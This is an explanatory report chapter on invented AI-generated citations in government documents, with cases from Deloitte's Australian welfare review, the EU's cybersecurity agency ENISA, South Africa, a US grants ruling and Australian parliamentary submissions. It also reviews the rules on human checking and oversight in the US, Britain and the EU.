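In the wind-farm example, the reviewer found the invented article before the ministry published anything. In several real cases, a journalist, an academic or an opposing lawyer found the invented sources only after publication. Some organisations have admitted that AI tools caused the errors. In other cases, people infer this from the kind of mistake.

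### Deloitte's report on Australian welfare rules

The best-documented case is from Australia, where two government departments have released their letters about it. In December 2024, the Department of Employment and Workplace Relations hired the consultancy Deloitte to review the Targeted Compliance Framework, under which an IT system automates penalties for people on unemployment benefits. According to the department's *Secretary statement on progress under the Targeted Compliance Framework Integrity Assurance program*, the review went online on 14 August 2025. Eight days later, a journalist asked the department about four of the review's sources. Chris Rudge, who studies health and welfare law at Sydney University, had alerted the media, according to Fortune (2025).

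The journalist's email is among the documents released by the Department of Employment and Workplace Relations (2025). On six pages, Deloitte's report cited two books attributed to the legal scholar Lisa Burton Crawford, who confirmed that she had written neither. She had written blog posts with similar titles and a book on the Australian constitution. An article attributed to Carolyn Adams also appeared not to exist. A fourth source, by Terry Carney, was a real article with the wrong title. Deloitte had used it to support a recommendation about modular software, but the journalist described it as an argument against overly strict conditions on welfare, so correcting the title alone would not have fixed the citation.

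In a letter to the Department of Finance on 2 September, Deloitte (2025) admitted that generative AI had produced the errors. The employment department had agreed to the use of AI to analyse computer code. But just before issuing the report, Deloitte's staff also used ChatGPT and the firm's own tool, MyAssist, to shorten a summary of a court case and to "complete and format" the citations. They gave the tools the full list of sources and the draft citations.

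A model asked to complete a citation may fill any gap with a plausible but invented title or page number. MyAssist ran on GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o. George (2026), in *The Next National Security Challenge Is Research Integrity*, cites a study in which GPT-3.5 invented 55% of its references and another in which GPT-4o invented about one in five. The models in those studies wrote references from scratch, so their error rates should be lower when they format an existing list.

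Deloitte also wrote in its letter that people had reviewed the output and "corrected some errors" but missed others. The firm had trained all the staff involved to check AI output against source materials. In a letter of apology six weeks later, Deloitte (2025) accepted that "appropriate review and oversight processes were not followed". Both statements can be true if somebody reviewed the citations without opening the sources.

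Deloitte told the Department of Finance that it had told the employment department what caused the errors. Tania Rishniw, a deputy secretary at the employment department, replied that Deloitte's staff had apologised for poorly transcribed citations but had never mentioned generative AI. She asked the firm to correct its statement in writing.

A corrected report appeared on 3 October. Deloitte said that a review under its chief risk officer had led to changes in the citations and the court summary, but not in any finding or recommendation. This is the firm's own judgement, but it is plausible because much of the work concerned computer code. The Department of Employment and Workplace Relations replaced the report again in February 2026 to make further corrections, according to its *Targeted Compliance Framework Assurance Review* (2025).

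iAfrica reports that Deloitte returned $290,000 of the $440,000 it had charged, but the official figure is A$97,587.11, about 22% of the price. This was the contract's final instalment, which Rishniw had demanded in her letter. A department spokesperson confirmed to CFO Dive that the refund was over A$97,000, and the Finance Department gave the same amount at a Senate hearing, according to the Australian Greens' *Greens slam Deloitte’s unethical behaviour and measly refund over AI report bungle* (2025). The larger figure probably began as a currency conversion. Fortune gave $290,000 as the price of the whole report, and A$440,000 is about US$286,000 at the exchange rate CFO Dive used. Someone may then have mistaken the price in US dollars for the refund. A refund of $290,000 looks reasonable, and a reader would have to open the department's letter to find the mistake.

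### Four other government documents

iAfrica and George describe similar errors in other official reports:

| Document | Errors | Who found them | Role of AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deloitte's health plan for Newfoundland and Labrador, Canada | Fake citations in a 526-page report | The Independent, a news outlet, in November 2025 | iAfrica reports it as the cause |
| US "Make America Healthy Again" report on children's health, May 2025 | Studies that don't exist, wrong authors and journals | Journalists | Suspected from markers in the links |
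| Threat reports by ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, 2025 | 26 of 492 footnotes in one report | Researchers at a German university | Admitted, according to iAfrica |
| South Africa's draft national AI policy, April 2026 | At least 6 of 67 sources | Article One, a civil rights group, and the press | The minister's "most plausible explanation" |

In the American case, The Washington Post found the text "oaicite" attached to links in dozens of footnotes. OpenAI's ChatGPT leaves this marker in links, so it is good evidence that somebody used the chatbot. It doesn't show whether anyone opened the sources afterwards, and a link copied from a chatbot can lead to a real study. The White House press secretary called the errors "formatting issues", and the government published a corrected version within hours.

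South Africa's communications minister, Solly Malatsi, withdrew the draft policy in late April and promised consequences for those responsible for drafting and quality assurance. iAfrica calls this the first time a government has formally withdrawn an official document over AI hallucinations.

iAfrica describes ENISA's reports as "riddled" with invented sources, which seems too strong for the report with a published count, where about 5% of the footnotes were wrong. But a short check would probably have revealed the problem. If someone had looked up 53 randomly chosen footnotes, they would have had a 95% chance of finding at least one of the 26 bad ones. At five minutes each, that takes about four and a half hours. For the South African policy, 26 sources would have been enough, or a little over two hours.

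### The ruling on teen-pregnancy grants

An American court has also considered false citations in a government document. In June 2026, the US Department of Health and Human Services published new conditions for grants from its Teen Pregnancy Prevention Program. Grantees would have to teach "body literacy", roughly, knowing how a healthy body works. Crosscheck's *The Footnotes Were the New Part* (2026) reports that the department supported this idea with seven citations.

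Two counties and two organisations sued. One of their lawyers, Kate Talmor, looked up all seven citations and described the results in a sworn declaration. Two of the articles appeared to be invented. Three others named real authors, but the journals cited had never published the work. Those authors had written articles with similar titles elsewhere, but these didn't support the department's claims. One, which the department had cited on the decisions of adolescents, was about sexually transmitted infections among adults with several partners. Nobody challenged the remaining two citations. Crosscheck later writes that five citations "were not real", although only two on its own list appeared to be invented.

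Judge Christopher Cooper called such references "a hallmark of AI-generated citations". He inferred AI use from the pattern of errors, and the department has not admitted it. HealthDay presented the false sources as the main news, but the ruling also rested on a problem that would have existed even if all seven citations had been correct. By law, most of the money must go to copies of programmes that have already proven effective in a rigorous evaluation. The U.S. District Court (2026) noted uncontested evidence that no existing body-literacy programme met the department's conditions, which left no programme to copy.

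*Order on Plaintiffs' Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (Cooper, 2026) blocked the new policy until a final ruling. It did not restore the funding that the department had cancelled for more than 50 programmes in June (Langreo, 2026, *Court Blocks Trump Admin.'s Abstinence Emphasis in Teen Pregnancy Program*). The plaintiffs could still lose the case.

### Submissions to the Australian parliament

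False sources can also enter official documents through the evidence that citizens, companies and campaign groups send to parliamentary inquiries, which committees use in their reports. Guardian Australia looked for invented references in all submissions to the current Australian parliament. *Il Parlamento australiano è invaso da studi inventati dall'IA* (2026), from the Italian news agency AGI, describes the method. A program extracted the references and compared them with several academic databases, and journalists then manually checked the submissions that had many unmatched references.

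At least 39 submissions contained apparently invented references, and in some of them, none of the cited works existed. More than 100 submissions contained links with a tag that ChatGPT adds automatically, although these links may lead to real sources. The count of 39 probably understates AI errors, since the method can't detect AI-written text that cites nothing. The submitters came from across the political spectrum, and many told the newspaper they hadn't known AI could make this kind of mistake.

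Some of this material reached the committees' own reports. Christian Downie, a professor at the Australian National University, warned that members of parliament could base decisions on evidence that never existed.

One submission to an inquiry on family violence and suicide attributed an invented paper to the psychologist Divna Haslam and misrepresented her team's findings. Drilldown Reports, which wrote the submission, said it noticed the errors later but missed the deadline for corrections. A spokesperson called this a human error, not an AI error, because staff had failed to upload the right version. It seems to have been both, since the AI tool invented the reference and a person submitted it.

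The investigation also found that when someone checks a reference with an ordinary web search, Google's AI summary sometimes describes an invented paper as if it were real. In some cases, both Google's summary and ChatGPT gave the submission itself as their source, so a reviewer could mistake the original error for independent confirmation. Reviewers can avoid this by looking for the paper in the journal itself.

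### Few confirmed cases in energy, economics and the environment

Most of the official documents known to contain invented sources are about welfare, health or technology. Few cases have been confirmed in energy, economic or environmental analysis, and the two clearest come from people trying to influence a government. Neither is a government's own cost estimate, economic forecast or impact assessment.

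On 26 August 2025, the politician Frank Pangallo gave a parliamentary committee a list of research papers about a harmful algal bloom off South Australia and asked government scientists to review them. According to a minister's speech published by the Parliament of South Australia (2025), the scientists searched academic databases and found no papers with those titles, authors and dates. Some links were dead or led to unrelated articles. One reference named M.L. Richlen, a researcher at the Woods Hole Oceanographic Institution in the United States. The article wasn't in the journal issue given, and she confirmed in writing that she had not written it.

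The minister said that Pangallo first blamed a mistyped link, then his staff, before admitting that he had used an AI application. The minister is a political opponent of Pangallo, which is a reason for some caution about his account of the excuses, but the failed searches and Richlen's letter are easier to verify.

The energy case is a submission by Rainforest Reserves Australia, a group that campaigns against renewable energy, to a Senate inquiry into misinformation on climate and energy. *Fake news on everything from whales to wind farms*, from the ANU Institute for Climate, Energy and Disaster Solutions, reports that the submission included wind farms and academic articles that don't exist. According to RenewEconomy's *‘Sloppy’, ‘misleading’, and funded by whom?*, senators later questioned the group about inaccurate claims and its funding. An invented wind farm can lead to a false number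 more directly than an invented article can, because an analyst could add its capacity to a regional total.

Official analysis in these fields may still contain AI errors, even though few cases have been found. Anyone can look up a cited title online in a few minutes. To find the wrong battery price in the island's cost table, they would need the manufacturer's quotation, which ministries usually keep confidential. To find a faulty control variable, they would need the data, the code and some training in statistics. Journalists will therefore keep finding more false citations than false numbers, whichever is more common.

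The cases also can't show how often official documents contain invented sources. They became public because somebody checked the sources, often an opponent with a reason to. Nobody knows how many similar documents went unchecked, or how many invented references officials removed before publication. The *Lancet* audit of medical papers avoided this problem by scanning a whole literature, but nobody in these cases did the same for government reports.

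False citations suggest that nobody opened the sources, which is a good reason to check the numbers as well. They don't prove that a document's conclusions are wrong, as the wind-farm example showed.

### American agencies and high-impact AI

Chiara Gallese, a researcher in AI law quoted by iAfrica, blamed ENISA's errors on its process, which she said had no mandatory verification step and no clear rule on using AI. Many governments have rules on checking, but few of them require anyone to verify a particular figure or source in a policy report.

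In the United States, civilian agencies follow memo M-25-21, which the White House budget office issued in April 2025. George says the memo prioritizes faster adoption while keeping minimum safeguards for high-impact AI. AI is high-impact if its output is a principal basis for decisions with a legal, material, binding or significant effect on people's rights or safety. An agency must test such a system before using it, write an impact assessment, monitor the system, train its operators and make sure people oversee it. An agency that fails to meet these requirements must stop using the system unless its chief AI officer grants a written waiver.

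An impact assessment covers the system's purpose, the quality of its data and its likely effects, and includes the results of an independent review within the agency. But the agency assesses the system as a whole once and updates that assessment later, so the assessment can't show that a particular cost table mistakenly includes only the price of the cells.

The definition doesn't say how much a person must do before the AI output stops being the "principal basis". This matters particularly for the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), whose analyses support limits on pollution. Suppose an AI agent drafts an estimate of how many illnesses a limit on soot would prevent, and an official edits the text and approves it. The agency could argue that the principal basis for the limit is the official's judgement, so it doesn't have to write an impact assessment. Critics could answer that the official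 merely accepted the agent's figure, and that the decision rested on that figure. The safeguards will cover almost no policy analysis if light editing is enough. Counting every AI-drafted paragraph would instead require agencies to write impact assessments for systems that only correct spelling.

### The legal risk of AI-assisted rulemaking

A court can check an American regulation even if nobody in the agency did. Under the Administrative Procedure Act, judges can set aside a rule that is "arbitrary and capricious". Since a 1983 Supreme Court decision on car safety, an agency has had to show that it examined the relevant data and that its choice follows from the facts, regardless of who or what wrote the draft. If the Transportation Department produces a regulation with Gemini in 20 minutes, its lawyers may have to defend every important step of the reasoning two years later.

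The law doesn't specify which checks an agency must carry out, but opponents have a strong incentive to find whatever the agency missed. Talmor's work on the seven citations is one example. A company that would have to spend $50 million to comply with a new rule can easily pay someone to open every source.

One false source doesn't necessarily defeat a rule, because judges must consider whether an error did any harm, much as an analyst considers whether an error is material. If five sound studies and one invented one supported a limit on soot, the limit would probably survive, since the agency could have reached the same decision without the invented study. The agency would have much more trouble if the invented study were the only evidence that the limit prevents illness.

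A court may also be unable to review the document. In the teen-pregnancy case, the government argued that Congress had left the choice of priorities to the department and that the funding notices weren't final decisions. The court rejected both arguments because the law on the programme contains standards that a judge can apply, and the notices already excluded applicants who didn't meet the new conditions. But the court contrasted this with cases in which Congress gives an agency a lump sum and almost unlimited discretion over how to spend it. Judges would have little basis for intervening if an agency cited an invented study for such a spending decision.

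Court review also comes late and only if somebody sues. Programmes had already lost their funding by the time the court ruled on the grants. An internal forecast that leads a minister to drop an idea will probably never come before a judge, because the public may not know it exists.

### British guidance and energy regulators

The British *AQuA Book* comes closer to requiring a check of the analysis itself, because its independent assurer must do more than read and approve the text. The original 2015 edition followed a failure unrelated to AI. In 2012, the Department for Transport cancelled the award of a major rail franchise after finding serious errors in its own modelling.

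The book is guidance, so an official who ignores it breaks no law. The likely consequences are criticism from auditors or a parliamentary committee and, in a bad case, a cancelled decision. This is a weaker threat than a lawsuit, but the guidance applies before publication and covers internal analysis that no court would see.

In 2025 Ofgem, which regulates gas and electricity in Great Britain, published guidance for energy companies and their technology suppliers on the ethical use of AI. Ofgem expects a company's leadership to remain accountable for its AI systems, and the amount of human oversight to depend on the risk. The guidance creates no new legal duties, but companies must still meet their licence conditions. An energy supplier that overcharges its customers can't excuse itself by blaming a model. Ofgem can fine a company up to 10% of its turnover for breaching its licence, but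 a company that skipped a check would not be fined if no breach resulted.

US state utility commissions, including those in Connecticut and Kansas, set electricity prices in proceedings that resemble a trial. A utility that wants to charge more submits its calculations with sworn testimony from an expert. Consumer advocates and other parties can ask for the spreadsheets behind the testimony and question the expert. If an AI agent did the calculation, the expert still has to explain it under oath. If they can't, the commission can give the evidence little weight or refuse to let the utility recover the cost from its customers.

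This is much more demanding than a signature on a report, because the people checking would gain from finding an error. It also depends on an opponent having money and expertise. A large industrial customer may hire its own economist to examine a price increase, but perhaps nobody will look closely at a small charge spread over a million households.

### Disclosure and refunds in contracts

Governments that buy analysis can put requirements into the contract. iAfrica reports that "the Canadian government" changed its terms for bidders after the errors in Deloitte's health plan became known, though it may mean the provincial government, since the plan was for a province. Bidders must now disclose "all intended uses of AI and/or machine learning", and the buyer may assess the risks before or after awarding the contract.

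Disclosure helps a buyer decide what to check. If Deloitte had told the Australian department that a chatbot would complete the citations, someone there might have looked up a few of them. But bidders only have to disclose the AI use they intend, and a consultant may decide to use a chatbot the night before a deadline. The terms, as iAfrica describes them, also don't require anyone to verify the output, so a firm could disclose all its AI use and still deliver an invented source.

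George suggests a stronger condition: governments should require an audit of the references in research they commission before it is published, much as they require financial audits. Reference-checking software could do much of this work.

Payment terms are another way to encourage checking. The Australian department recovered the last instalment because it had made the payment conditional on a report of professional quality, and because Deloitte admitted that it had not followed its own policy on telling clients about AI. Whether a refund of this size changes a firm's behaviour depends on how likely the firm is to be caught. If a careful check of the references cost A$10,000 and the refund of A$97,587 were the only penalty, the check would save money only if it cut the chance of a refund by more than about 10 percentage points. The damage to Deloitte's reputation was presumably much larger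 than the refund, but a small firm that nobody writes about has less to fear. A contract could correct for this by requiring a larger refund, but firms might then raise their prices or become less willing to report their own errors.

### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

The best-known law on human oversight is the European Union's AI Act. Article 14 requires developers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Those people must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output correctly, disregard that output and stop the system. They must also remain aware of automation bias, which few other laws mention. Article 26 requires the organisation using the system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. Breaches of these duties can lead to fines of up to €15 million or 3% of a company's worldwide turnover,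 whichever is higher, although each country decides whether its public authorities can be fined.

This covers little policy analysis. The Act lists the uses that count as high-risk, such as selecting job applicants, deciding who receives public benefits and operating safety components of the electricity supply. If the island were in the EU, Article 14 would apply to an AI system that kept its grid within safe limits, but generally not to an agent that compared the costs of a battery and a cable. The comparison may affect everyone on the island, but the list mostly covers decisions about individuals and the safety of equipment.

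Even for systems on the list, Article 14 mainly requires that a person be able to intervene. It requires two people to confirm a result separately only for certain systems that identify individuals by their faces or other physical features. People overseeing other systems don't have to compare a given output with its source.

The duties for high-risk systems are also not yet in force. They were due to begin in August 2026 for most of the listed uses. According to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), the EU has postponed them to 2 December 2027, or to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own safety laws, such as machinery.

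Article 50 of the Act is more relevant to policy reports. An organisation that publishes AI-generated text to inform the public on matters of public interest must disclose that AI generated it, unless a person has reviewed the text and someone takes editorial responsibility for it. The Act doesn't specify how thorough this review must be. An official who read the island's cost table, found $120 million for the battery reasonable and put their name to the report could probably rely on the exemption and not tell readers that an AI system had drawn up the table.
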